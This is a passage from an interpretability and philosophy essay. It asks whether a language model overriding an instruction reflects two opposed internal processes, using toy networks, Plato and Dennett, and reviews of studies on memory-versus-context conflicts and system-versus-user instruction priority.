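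The principle is also much more likely to hold for states such as rest and motion than for pushes and pulls. Nothing can have two different overall motions at once, but gravity and friction can act on the same block in opposite directions. In network B, the cue raises the unit $v$ by 3, the instruction lowers it by 2, and $v$ takes the value 1. One unit can therefore combine opposed influences without a separate unit for each. Plato allows for this difficulty, since Socrates only assumes the principle and agrees to give up whatever depends on it if it turns out to be false.

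The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a successful argument from opposition can show where a division must exist but not what the parts are like. To describe the parts, Plato relies on other evidence, such as the fact that young children are full of anger long before they can reason. McAleer (2020) also points out in *Plato's Republic* that when someone is both very hungry and very tired, the two desires compete and the stronger will probably win, but this shows only that the person has many desires, not a divided soul. Literal conflict in an instruction override wouldn't require a division as deep as Plato's. Two opposing processes would be enough, whether or not they belong to different faculties.

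### Five conditions

The five conditions below are a synthesis. They draw on the work on intervention, causal abstraction and double dissociation, but none of the authors discussed so far proposes them as a set. A claim that two processes in a network conflict on a particular prompt is justified if:

1. Each process has its own variable that affects the output, and an experimenter can alter either process while the other keeps working as before. The experimenter fixes the mapping from the network to these variables before the test.
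2. Both variables are active on the very trial described as a conflict.
3. Each process, with the other neutralised, would produce an output incompatible with the other's.
4. The losing process still affects the result.
5. The two-process model predicts the effects of unseen interventions better than its rivals do.

Conditions 2 to 4 and the first sentence of condition 1 describe what a conflict is. Condition 5 and the rule about fixing the mapping concern the evidence for a conflict, since one could exist in a network that nobody has examined.

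Network A meets the first four conditions when both the cue and the instruction are present. The habit variable $h$ is then 3 and the instruction variable $i$ is 2. If $i$ is set to 0, "fonder" leads by 3, and if $h$ is set to 0, "heavy" leads by 2. When both are active, "fonder" leads by 1. Network B has the same opposed influences but fails condition 1, because its output doesn't depend on any variable that carries the habit alone.

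Condition 5 requires specific rivals. One is a *joint function*, which combines the cue and the instruction without computing a separate variable for either. This is a stronger claim than the one-function description, which fits every network, because it is true of a lookup table but false of network A. Another rival is *early selection*, in which the network selects which response to produce before it computes the other. A third is that the network uses different algorithms on different inputs, as combined causal models allow.

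### Early selection and the missing opponent

A fourth toy network shows how early selection differs from conflict. **Network D** first checks for the cue. If the cue is present, it computes $h = 3c$ and leaves $i$ at 0. If the cue is absent, it computes $i = 2r$ and leaves $h$ at 0. The output is again $d = h - i$.

Network D gives the same outputs as network A when at most one of the two inputs is present. When both are present, A subtracts one process's push from the other's and gives a margin of $3 - 2 = 1$, which makes "fonder" about 2.7 times as likely as "heavy". D runs only the winning process and gives a margin of 3, which makes "fonder" about 20 times as likely. Both networks override the instruction, but nothing in D pushes towards "heavy" on that prompt. Condition 4 excludes D because its margin is the same as it would be without the instruction.

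The size of the margin is therefore more informative than the winning word. In Wang's glossary prompts, the ordinary meaning of "doctor" cut the instructed answer's lead by about half, which is evidence against a simple form of early selection. But a reduced margin doesn't establish a conflict, because the lookup table in network C stores the same value of 1 for that prompt.

Early selection can also produce the same number. Suppose a modified network D still computes only the habit when the cue is present, but any instruction in the prompt weakens the habit from 3 to 1. This might happen because additional text lowers the probability a model assigns to every familiar ending. The margin is then 1, although the network has computed nothing in favour of "heavy". An experimenter could check for this by replacing the instruction with an irrelevant one of similar length.

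Averages are even easier to misread. If a network selects the habit alone on 60% of prompts and the instruction alone on 40%, its average margin is

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 1$$

The average margin is 1, as it would be under opposition, but no single prompt has that margin. This is Hobbes's alternation spread over many prompts, and it is the reason for condition 2. The experimenter has to look at the individual overrides, where "fonder" would lead by 3 under this mixture and by 1 under opposition.

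Interventions separate the candidates better. The table gives the predicted $d$ on a prompt with both the cue and the instruction.

| Change | A: two opposed processes | D: early selection | C: lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Set the habit variable to 0 | −2 | 0 | depends on the map |
| Set the instruction variable to 0 | 3 | 3 | depends on the map |
| Train the habit down from 3 to 1 on prompts without an instruction | −1 | 1 | 1 |
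| Double the strength of the cue | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The second row also shows why experimenters should neutralise the habit inside the network rather than by editing the prompt. If they delete the proverb from the prompt, network D no longer detects the cue, so it computes the instruction and favours "heavy" by 2, just as A does. This would make it seem that a push towards "heavy" had been there all along. Setting $h$ to 0 after the selection gives 0, because $i$ was never computed. The modified network D also gives 0, so this intervention exposes it even though its margin doesn't.

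The answer could change during training. Geiger and colleagues mention evidence that memorised solutions in neural networks gradually give way to general algorithms. The same network might therefore resemble the lookup table early in training and network A later, even though its outputs on the four original inputs stay the same throughout.

### Conditions that might exclude real conflicts

A good test of the conditions is whether ordinary human conflicts would meet them. Plato describes one in the story of Leontius, who passed some corpses at a place of execution and wanted to look at them but was also disgusted. He covered his eyes and struggled for a while, then ran up to the bodies and cursed his eyes as he looked.

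Leontius's case seems to satisfy conditions 2 to 4. The desire and the disgust were present together. He would have looked at once without the disgust and walked on without the desire. He eventually looked, but the disgust delayed him and left him angry with himself. Condition 1 is harder to satisfy because nobody could have identified the two variables in his brain and altered each separately. His conflict is therefore unproven by the standard proposed here, but it may still have been real. The standard can be stricter for networks because researchers can intervene on them far more precisely.

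Two processes can meet condition 2 even if only one is visible in the output at any moment. Two lawyers who take turns to speak are in conflict because each still holds a position while the other speaks, which is not the case in Hobbes's alternation. Similarly, a model that reasons in writing before it answers might favour the instruction in one sentence and the habit in the next. An experimenter who claims a conflict over the whole response should therefore show that both variables stay active throughout it.

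The habit variable should count as "active" if its value differs clearly from its value on a matched prompt without the proverb. Requiring only a nonzero value excludes almost nothing, because almost every variable in a transformer is nonzero on every prompt. Zero may also have no special meaning, since a unit could rest at 5 and signal something by falling to 2.

Condition 3 is hard to test for prohibitions. In the case of the thirsty man, reason only forbids him to drink. If his thirst is removed, he still won't drink, but only because he no longer wants to, so his inaction doesn't show that reason had any effect. Prompts that forbid a word without specifying a replacement, like Rana's, pose the same problem. The experimenter can solve it by giving the man another motive to drink, such as politeness to a host, and checking whether reason still stops him. For a language model, this would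 mean removing the usual source of the forbidden word, making the word likely in some other way, and testing whether the prohibition still lowers its probability. Memo Trap doesn't need this extra step because its instructions specify the ending.

The instruction could lower the logit of "fonder" by 2, or it could leave it unchanged and raise the logit of "heavy" by 2. In both cases $d$ is 1, and condition 3 is met because the outputs exclude each other. But only in the first case does one process act directly against what the other promotes. In the second, the processes resemble the desires for champagne and a martini, in that each promotes a different word and they compete only because the model can choose just one next token. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by comparing each logit with that of a third word that neither the proverb nor the instruction favours.

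Neutralising a process can also disrupt the network so badly that it produces nonsense. Nonsense is incompatible with "fonder", so the condition would be too easy to meet if any change of output counted. The two-process model must therefore predict the particular output that each process would produce when the other is neutralised.

The most serious objection to condition 4 comes from winner-take-all contests. Suppose a network compares $3c$ (the habit) with $2r$ (the instruction) and passes on only the larger one. When both inputs are present, the final margin is 3, as in network D, so the instruction leaves no trace in the output. Yet the two still conflict, because the network compares them and the instruction would win if its strength doubled to 4.

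This network has a conflict over which response to select, but none over the word after the selection. The experimenter can apply the conditions to the comparison, where the relevant result is the difference of 1 between the two strengths. Network D has no conflict at either stage, because it selects the habit whenever it finds the cue, no matter how strong the instruction is. A researcher who reports a conflict should therefore say where in the network it happens.

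Condition 5 would be impossible to meet if the comparison included the full network, since the complete list of weights and activations predicts everything the network does. Models must therefore be compared with others of roughly similar size, and researchers should choose the measure of success in advance. Otherwise they could add exceptions to a favoured model until it scored best.

### Opposed contributions and opposed aims

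The conditions also allow some cases that nobody would call a conflict in the psychological sense. A balance with 3 kilograms in the left pan and 2 in the right meets all of them, although weights have no desires. Each weight can change without the other, and both press down at the same time. Either one alone would tip the balance its own way. The lighter weight is outweighed but still has an effect, because leveling the pans takes only 1 more kilogram on the right, instead of the 3 it would take without that weight. A model with two opposed weights also predicts what will happen when someone swaps or removes them.

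The conditions are meant to settle only whether two processes make opposed causal contributions to one result. This objection would be fatal if they were meant to define conflict between aims, because an aim requires something more. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, but an aim seems to involve at least some tendency to pursue an outcome in different ways when circumstances change.

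A heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18 in the same room come closer to literal conflict than two weights on a balance do. Both run when the room is at 20 degrees, and each increases its output as the room gets further from its own setting. If someone opens a window on a cold day, the heater compensates, whereas the lighter weight on a balance does not press harder because it is outweighed. Few people would say a heater has desires, though, so even this kind of correction may not be enough. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a disabled attention head, and that alone is weak evidence that anything in the model has an aim.

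Plato's argument moves quickly over this gap, beginning with opposed pulls and ending with parts of the soul that can rule, rebel and agree with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars take the parts to be merely conceptual, but the text read at face value treats each part as something like an independent agent. McAleer notes that this reading risks a regress. If appetite can agree to be ruled, it starts to look like a small person, who would presumably have a soul with three parts, and so on. Taking the agreement as a metaphor avoids the regress but doesn't explain how the parts come to agree.

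The same gap separates two readings of the "fonder" example. In the first, one process contributes 3 logits to "fonder" while another contributes 2 to "heavy". In the second, part of the model wants to finish the proverb while another part wants to obey the user. An experiment that met all five conditions would support the first reading but would not show whether the second is true.

### Literal, real and convenient descriptions

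Carrie Figdor, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, would resist drawing the line between mere causes and minds too confidently. *Literalism* is her view that when biologists apply psychological terms to other organisms, or to parts of organisms such as neurons, the terms should be understood as referring to the same properties as in humans. Human vision isn't the standard for all vision, and she thinks the same holds for capacities like deciding. Under Literalism, each such statement is a literal claim that may be true or false. She restricts the view to biology because of the current evidence, and says that advances in artificial intelligence may well remove this restriction.

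Much of Figdor's case rests on mathematical models that fit both humans and other systems. For example, the *drift-diffusion model* treats a decision as noisy evidence that gradually builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of two options. It fits the behaviour of fruit flies as well as people. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor's main rival is the view that "decision" has a thinner, technical meaning when applied to flies. She answers that defenders of this view need a reason for the distinction that doesn't assume humans are special. That demand is fair, and it also applies to anyone who says that "conflict" must be a metaphor when the subject is a neural network.

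*Why I am not a literalist* (Drayson, 2020) objects that Figdor's argument depends on controversial interpretations of scientific modelling. The standard drift-diffusion model shows why interpretation matters. It has a single running total that evidence for one option raises and evidence for the other lowers, much like the unit $v$ in network B. Its success in predicting choices doesn't show that each option has its own process. So even if "decides" is literally true of a system that fits the model, "contains two conflicting processes" may be false of it. Literalism concerns what psychological words refer to, so a researcher who accepts it still needs the five conditions, or something like them, to establish what is happening in a particular network.

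*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a more lenient standard for what is real. Its simplest examples are grids of 900 dots that show five black bars under varying amounts of random noise. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every dot. Such patterns also support prediction, so people can make money by betting on them. This separates everyday explanations of people by their beliefs and desires from astrology, which has made money for people who sell it but not for people who bet on it.

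By this standard, "habit minus instruction" is a real pattern in the outputs of networks A, B and C, because $d = 3c - 2r$ summarises all four outputs of each network. Dennett stresses that such a pattern need not correspond to a matching process underneath. He produced similar bars in two ways, by adding noise to perfect bars and by sharpening a blurred image, and argued that it can be reasonable to ignore the difference. Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers could just as reasonably ignore the difference between A and C.

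The claim that two processes conflict, however, is about how the network produces the output. The relevant data therefore include what happens when an experimenter changes a variable, retrains the habit or doubles the cue, and the short formula fits those data for A but not for C. Dennett could accept this without giving up his view, because condition 5 also relies on using a pattern to predict results, including the results of interventions as well as ordinary outputs.

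Dennett's account causes more difficulty when two patterns do equally well. He imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and expects many errors, and Brown, who bets on a complicated one that makes fewer errors but takes more work. Both may get rich from their bets. Two observers could even disagree about a person's beliefs and make different predictions in important cases, with neither doing better in the long run. Dennett concludes that "nothing deeper would settle the issue", so the choice between their descriptions is practical.

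A stronger view is that the choice of description is *always* practical. Williams and colleagues come close to this view when they discuss sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a network's activations as a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Changing the settings changes the number of features and may split one feature into several finer ones. Many researchers regard this as a problem, but Williams and colleagues reply that it is one only if one assumes there is a single true set of features to find. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the real one, and how much detail is useful depends on the purpose.

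Probably no single number of processes is correct at every level of detail. The habit that produces "fonder" might split into one process that recognises the proverb and another that recalls its last word. The level of detail affects the number of processes more than it affects whether they oppose each other. If the habit is split in two, the instruction still opposes both parts. A coarser description that merges the habit and the instruction into one function leaves out the opposition but does not contradict it.

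The five conditions are stricter than Geiger and colleagues' standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. A two-process model could be true of network C by their standard and still explain little. The stricter conditions are appropriate because researchers who report a conflict inside a network usually mean to explain the network's failures.

In some networks, two models of similar size may predict the effects of unseen interventions equally well, even though only one contains opposed variables. Further experiments of the same kind would then not favour describing the override as a conflict, and choosing that description would be a matter of convenience. If both models contain opposed variables and differ only in which activations carry them, the choice between the models may be just as arbitrary, but whether there is a conflict doesn't depend on that choice.

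## Tests on trained associations contradicted by the prompt

The published experiments closest to the "fonder" case give a model a statement that contradicts its training and then ask about it. For example, a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" is the trained response, and "London" is the answer the prompt supports. Few of these prompts contain an explicit instruction, so answering "Warsaw" often doesn't violate one. The five conditions for conflict still apply, because one answer comes from the weights and an incompatible one from the text.

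### Memory heads and copying heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised capital for 43% of them and the capital in the prompt for 26%. Yu and colleagues described the two sources as "causing competition within the model".

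To find the components involved, they converted each attention head's output directly into logits and measured how much it favoured "Warsaw" over "London". In 200 prompts, a *memory head* in layer 15 consistently favoured the memorised capital. An *in-context head* in layer 19 favoured the capital in the prompt. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 on all the prompts raised the share of in-context answers to 86.2% and reduced memorised answers to 4%. Other changes had smaller effects. Amplifying the memory head, for example, raised memorised answers only to 50%.

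A factor of −0.7 reverses the head's contribution, which is a different test from removing it. The toy networks illustrate why the difference matters. The table shows how $d$, the lead of "fonder" over "heavy", changes under interventions on the unit that gives "fonder" its lead when both the cue and the instruction are present.

| Network | Original $d$ | Unit set to 0 | Unit multiplied by −0.7 |
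|---|---|---|---|
| A: two opposed processes | 1 | −2 | −4.1 |
| B: one mixed unit | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| C: lookup table | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| D: early selection | 3 | 0 | −2.1 |

Setting the unit to 0 puts "heavy" ahead only in network A, but reversing the unit does so in all four networks. Both early selection and a joint function therefore predict the flip that Yu and colleagues found.

The memory head is also a poor candidate for a general memory process. Its weights mostly promote words connected with geography. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a collection of varied facts, both memorised and in-context answers became rarer and invalid answers became more common. The experiment on capitals partly tests whether one answer takes over when the source of the other is weakened. It doesn't test whether copying still works the same way after the change, or whether the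 capital the model doesn't name still affects the margin, because the main results show only which city the model names.

### Heads that suppress the copied word

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the false answer in 96% of them. They tracked the logits of "Apple" and "Google" with the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream to logits after every layer. Both logits rose to about 15 by the end, and the logit of "Google" became the higher of the two after the fifth layer. Without a third company for comparison, this may show only that the network was raising the logits of company names in general, rather than running two processes side by side.

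Several heads in the later layers raised the logit of "Google" relative to that of "Apple". Two others, one in each of the last two layers, supplied about 70% of all the attention heads' support for the fact that Apple makes the iPhone. Both took their input mainly from the word "Google" and lowered its logit, and neither gave "Apple" an unusual boost. The heads that favour the fact therefore do so by reducing copying rather than by recalling the fact, and reducing copying requires no information about who makes the iPhone.

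Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight that these two heads give to the false answer by five, and the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. This is better evidence against early selection than the capitals experiment. They made the change in the last two of twelve layers, when little computation remained. If the network had selected "Google" early and never computed "Apple", suppressing "Google" should usually have produced some other word. A joint function could still explain the result, because it can rank "Apple" second without a separate variable for the fact.

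The experiment therefore gives evidence about whether the losing answer is active and what the model would output without the winning one. It doesn't establish that there are two variables that can be altered separately. It also mostly concerns prompts on which the trained response lost, whereas in an override the trained response wins.

### What the reproduction found

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B and confirmed its main pattern. They also found that GPT-2 ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, although the prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model knew. In many of the others, the false statement may have contradicted only a weak trained association.

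More than half the prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, and the products' names usually began with the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can produce the "memorised" answer to such a prompt by copying it from the product's name. After the change to the two suppressing heads, the model gave more factual than false answers in only three subject areas: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. Some of the apparent competition between memory and copying may therefore have been competition between two words the model could copy. This weakens the case against early selection, since "Honda" could be a runner-up without the model recalling who makes the product.

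The prompt format mattered at least as much as the attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2's share of factual answers rose from 5% to about 50%. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" in the original format lowered it to 3.4%. GPT-2 was apparently completing a sentence it had just seen, regardless of the first word, so these prompts provide little evidence about how it follows instructions.

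In the question format, amplifying the two heads cut false answers from 2,171 to 175 but raised factual answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. Fewer than a third of the lost false answers became factual, and the rest became something else. This result would be expected if the heads suppress one word without recalling another. In the sentence format, however, about nine in ten of the lost answers became factual, so "something else was ready to take over" describes the sentence format well but the question format poorly.

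In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no comparable concentration. They disabled the one head that strongly favoured the false answer and, separately, boosted the two that most favoured the fact. These changes raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%. Either the work is spread over many heads or the logit lens fails to identify the important ones. Neither possibility implies a single process, but an experimenter has to find a process before altering it selectively.

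### Heads that swap roles

GPT-2 small already had one head that didn't fit the division. According to *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), head 0 in layer 10 helps the model recall capitals by passing the country's name to the final position. Ortu and colleagues found that this head, among others, promotes the false answer.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that some attention heads promote the true answer with one type of prompt and the false answer with another. Their prompts contradicted facts about capitals with either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. The table shows how switching off each of four heads in Gemma-2b changed the probabilities of the true and false answers.

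| Change in probability | Layer 8, head 0 | Layer 15, head 6 | Layer 9, head 3 | Layer 13, head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's answer, after a false sentence | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Prompt's answer, after a false paragraph | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Trained answer, after a false sentence | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Trained answer, after a false paragraph | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

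Removing either of the last two heads helped the prompt's answer against a single sentence and hurt it against a paragraph. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although "memory heads" would be the more natural name for heads whose removal helps the prompt's answer. The reversal is the same under either name.)

Some of this may come from measuring probabilities. If a paragraph in the prompt makes the false answer very likely, almost any damage to the network will make that answer less likely. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern for whole layers. Removing almost any component lowered the probability of the trained answer when nothing contradicted it, and raised it when a paragraph did. But general damage can't be the full explanation, because removing the first two heads still made the prompt's answer more likely.

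The effects of the interventions were also not additive. When the prompt included a paragraph contradicting the trained association, the trained answer had a probability of 0.03. The best single intervention raised it to 0.12 and the best three raised it to 0.24, but the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

These results count against identifying a process with a fixed set of heads. An experimenter who found the "memory process" using single sentences, then removed those heads for prompts with paragraphs, would partly be removing support for the answer given in the prompt. Such a process fails Sternberg's requirement of generality, because a change that affects only memory in one setting affects something else in another.

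One reply is to define the process at a higher level, by its role rather than by the heads that carry it out. A memory process could be a variable that carries support for the trained answer, whichever heads contribute to it. It could then remain the same process when the heads change, just as a football team still has a defence after two players swap positions.

Li and colleagues' own theory gives this reply some support. They describe a two-layer transformer with one head per layer that can both recall facts and copy a word that followed an earlier cue. The head in the second layer does both jobs. It recalls the fact if

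$$e^{C_2}C_4 > e^{C_1}C_3$$

and otherwise copies. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject of the fact. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it turns each into an answer. If someone removes the first head, the second can no longer find the word to copy and recalls facts instead, although its own weights haven't changed. The role of the head depends on what reaches it. Yet $C_3$ affects only copying and $C_4$ only recall, so by the test for processes with shared parts, this one head can contain two.

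The reply is empty if the memory process is just "whatever supports the trained answer", because every network that gives "Warsaw" some probability has such a process, even a lookup table. A more substantial version would require finding variables for memory and context using single sentences, fixing the mapping, and then predicting the results of swaps on prompts with paragraphs. Li and colleagues didn't run that test. Early selection could also explain why heads switch between supporting the trained answer and supporting the prompt's answer, if the network processes sentences and paragraphs differently. A joint function could explain the switch even more easily, since it gives no reason to expect each head to have a stable role.

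The paper's practical method avoids the unstable heads by keeping only those whose effect never points the wrong way in any type of conflict. It records their outputs in one run and adds scaled copies in a second run. This raised the share of Memo Trap proverbs that Llama 3 8B ended as instructed from 24.5% to 75.4%. This result is the closest to an instruction override, and it shows that a few heads can control the choice between habit and instruction. But a single internal setting for how much the model relies on the prompt could produce the same change. The experiment does not test whether habit and instruction can be altered separately, or whether both are active in the same failure.

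A high-level description that is true of one model may be false of another trained the same way. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small transformers on documents that state one value several times and later replace it once, so that the correct value is both the latest and the rarest. All 75 training runs reached at least 99.9% accuracy. Liao and Liang then edited the documents to make the latest value the common one. In one configuration, three runs that differed only in their random seed responded as a preference for rare values would predict on about 10%, 48% and 98% of the edited documents. Both values were in the prompt, so no trained fact was involved, but the result is a reason not to infer how language models in general work from one trained network.

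### Redefined words

Wang's glossary experiment, which redefines words (for example, "doctor" as "forest"), has the best control of these studies. In the control, a neutral word replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question, while the target ("forest") and the distractor ("hospital") stay the same, so differences in the two answers' length or frequency can't explain the result. Wang tested 176 redefinitions in four formats and averaged over six neutral words for each item. The target's lead over the distractor was smaller with the original word than with the neutral words. Wang calls this loss interference, and it averaged between 1.31 and 2.71 units of log-probability across the 11 model settings.

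The simplest two-process model does not fit how interference varied between words. In network A, the cue adds 3 to $d$ with or without the instruction. If trained associations worked this way, each extra unit by which a word favoured its usual associate without a definition should add about one unit of interference when the prompt gives a definition. Wang found an increase of only 0.086, or 0.114 after adjusting for word frequency and other factors. The increase was about 0.2 for arbitrary redefinitions such as "doctor" as "forest", and not distinguishable from zero for antonyms such as "small" as "big".

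Some shortfall is expected because the ordinary lead of "hospital" partly reflects a general preference between the two answers, and that preference cancels out in the comparison with a neutral word. But a slope this far below 1 is evidence against $d = h - i$ with a fixed $h$. The definition may weaken the ordinary association before it reaches the output, or the network may compute their effects together.

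For the patching experiment, Wang used only antonyms, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The patch copied activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions: the defined word, the target within the definition, and the word in the later question. Recovery was measured as

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}$$

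where $M$ is the target's logit minus the distractor's. Patching all three positions gave an average $R$ between 0.92 and 1.06, almost complete recovery. The best pair of positions, the defined word and the word in the question, gave 0.59 to 0.89 at the same layer.

High recovery is weaker evidence when the patch comes early. In three of the five models, the chosen layer was 2 or 3, where replacing the activations of "small" with those of a neutral word is close to editing the prompt. Network D showed that early selection can pass a test of that kind. The patches at layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are more informative.

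Wang also reported the two logits separately, which few of these studies do. In Gemma-2-2B, the full patch lowered the distractor's logit by 3.72 and raised the target's by 0.17. Without a third word for comparison, these changes fit two explanations, because adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. The familiar word may have been promoting its usual associate without weakening the defined answer, as in the champagne-and-martini arrangement, where neither process acts against the other's word. The patch could equally have restored support for the target while lowering all the logits together.

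In another control, Wang took the activation at the target's position from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the target's logit dropped by 7.6 to 16.9. This shows that the position matters, but the other item usually had a different target, so the patch also removed information about which word was correct.

The experiment doesn't show whether the definition still supports the target when the network follows the familiar meaning instead. Wang selected items on which the familiar word reduced the target's lead, whether or not it reversed the order, and didn't analyse the reversals separately. An experimenter could take only the items where "tiny" ranks above "big", remove the definition's influence inside the network, and check whether the lead of "tiny" grows. If it doesn't, the definition wasn't opposing the familiar meaning in those failures.

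Of the five conditions, Wang's design best tests whether the losing side still affects the result, and it measures this for each item. When the model answers correctly, the trained association loses but still affects the margin, which is evidence against simple early selection. The design also shows that each side favours a different answer when the other is absent. It doesn't isolate a variable for either process, and a joint function could produce every result.

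### When the prompt or memory prevails

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models. Larger models tended to give memorised answers more often, as Yu and colleagues had found, but the wording of the question could matter far more than size. Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital with the original question, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country.

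Under the two-process model, this swing must come from a change in the strength of one or both processes, whereas under early selection it comes from a change of route. Margins on individual prompts could help distinguish these explanations, since a change of strength should shift most margins by a similar amount, while a change of route should produce two clusters. Fouilhé and colleagues report average margins from the logit lens, which show a clear preference only in the second half of the layers. That fits a late contest, but a network could also make the choice earlier in a form that the lens doesn't reveal.

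Two of their controls matter for any future test. In the first, they inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 38.8 points in one Ministral model. Because added text alone can change the results this much, a test that adds an instruction needs a control of the same length. In the second, they asked for each fact without contradicting it first. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters never produced the right author of a book, so when these models repeated a false author from the prompt, there was no sign of a trained answer strong enough to oppose it.

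Fouilhé and colleagues did not intervene on components, so they did not test whether the two processes could be altered separately or whether both were active. Their results show that a two-process model with one fixed strength for memory and one for context would predict poorly.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tests explicit instructions. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received 100 questions, each with a false one-sentence document. When told to use only the document, they followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 still followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. In these failures, text in the prompt overrode an instruction to rely on training, the reverse of what happened with "fonder". DeepSeek had answered only 39.6% of a larger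 set of these questions correctly without a document, so it may often not have known the answer.

Early selection, in which the instruction determines the source and the model then takes its answer from it, fits most of these results at least as well as conflict does. But under the instruction to use its own knowledge, Llama followed the document for 55.9% of obscure facts and 27.3% of popular ones. If the network selects a source first, the selection must depend on how well it has learned the fact, so it must already have drawn on its memory to some extent. Jeripity Venkata recorded only the answers, so the experiment shows that the two instructions produce incompatible outputs but can't show whether the losing answer affected the margin. A joint function of the document, the instruction and the fact's popularity would give the same figures.

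Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for the layer at which a second answer appears. They trained GPT2-XL on invented biographies, some of which gave the same person two different universities or employers, and compared it with a copy trained without the contradictions. In both models, certainty about the next word rose steadily up to layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept rising in the copy but fell in the model trained on contradictory facts. Pham and colleagues conclude that the model settles on an answer early and that the competing fact affects its prediction only in the last layers.

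If that is right, the second answer appears after a preliminary choice, whereas under early selection it would never appear. But a model trained on biographies that name two universities equally often should end up uncertain between them, and a joint function trained on the same biographies would be uncertain too. Pham and colleagues found no attention heads that settle such conflicts in general, and they suggest that separate circuits may store the two facts. Replacing the output of the most effective attention layer changed GPT2-XL's answer in 23.5% of cases. To show that the stored facts oppose each other, they would also need to remove one and find that support for the other stays the same.

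## Tests on conflicting system and user instructions

In many applications, a language model receives instructions from both a developer and a user. The developer writes a *system message*, which applies to the whole conversation and is usually meant to take priority over the user's requests. If the system message asks for plain text and the user asks for JSON, a format for structured data, the model can't satisfy both. On the two-process view, each instruction has its own variable, and each variable makes the format it corresponds to more likely. A simpler possibility is that the network resolves the conflict and keeps a single *decision variable*, which records only the outcome.

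### What "priority" consists of

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as JSON against plain text, or a reply that begins with "Hello" against one that begins with "Greetings". A program checked which constraint each response met. All eight models followed a constraint more than 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When the system message contained one constraint and the user's message contained the other, the share of responses that followed the system message ranged from 10%, in Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%. Since the models could follow each constraint alone, the low figures come from how they handle the conflict.

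As a control, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both constraints in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed a constraint 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system message than when it came first in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often.

A system message comes before the user's message, has a special role in the chat format, and often has wording that marks it as policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these features separately in 14 open-weight models and scored 1,887,356 replies. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages.

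In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy at the start over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was a real system message than when the same labelled text was in a user message. The drop appeared in every model and ranged from 6 to 49 points. The system role may not be the cause, because the chat formats also place tool descriptions beside the system message. The drop did not appear in tasks about output format, which involved no such tools.

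If each source had a fixed strength, contests between two sources should predict contests among three or five. Adding one strength per source to a model based on order improved such predictions for both gpt-oss models and in most tests of Qwen 3.5, but in only 3 of 10 tests of Qwen 3. Including the task's position in the prompt improved them in every test. A researcher looking for a "system priority" variable in these models could therefore find one that tracks order instead.

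### Decoding the winner

Balp-Straffon and colleagues recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it wrote anything, and trained linear probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. After they balanced the two outcomes, the best probe was right 97% of the time. A classifier given only the conflicting constraints, the wording of the messages and which constraint was in the system message was right 80% of the time.

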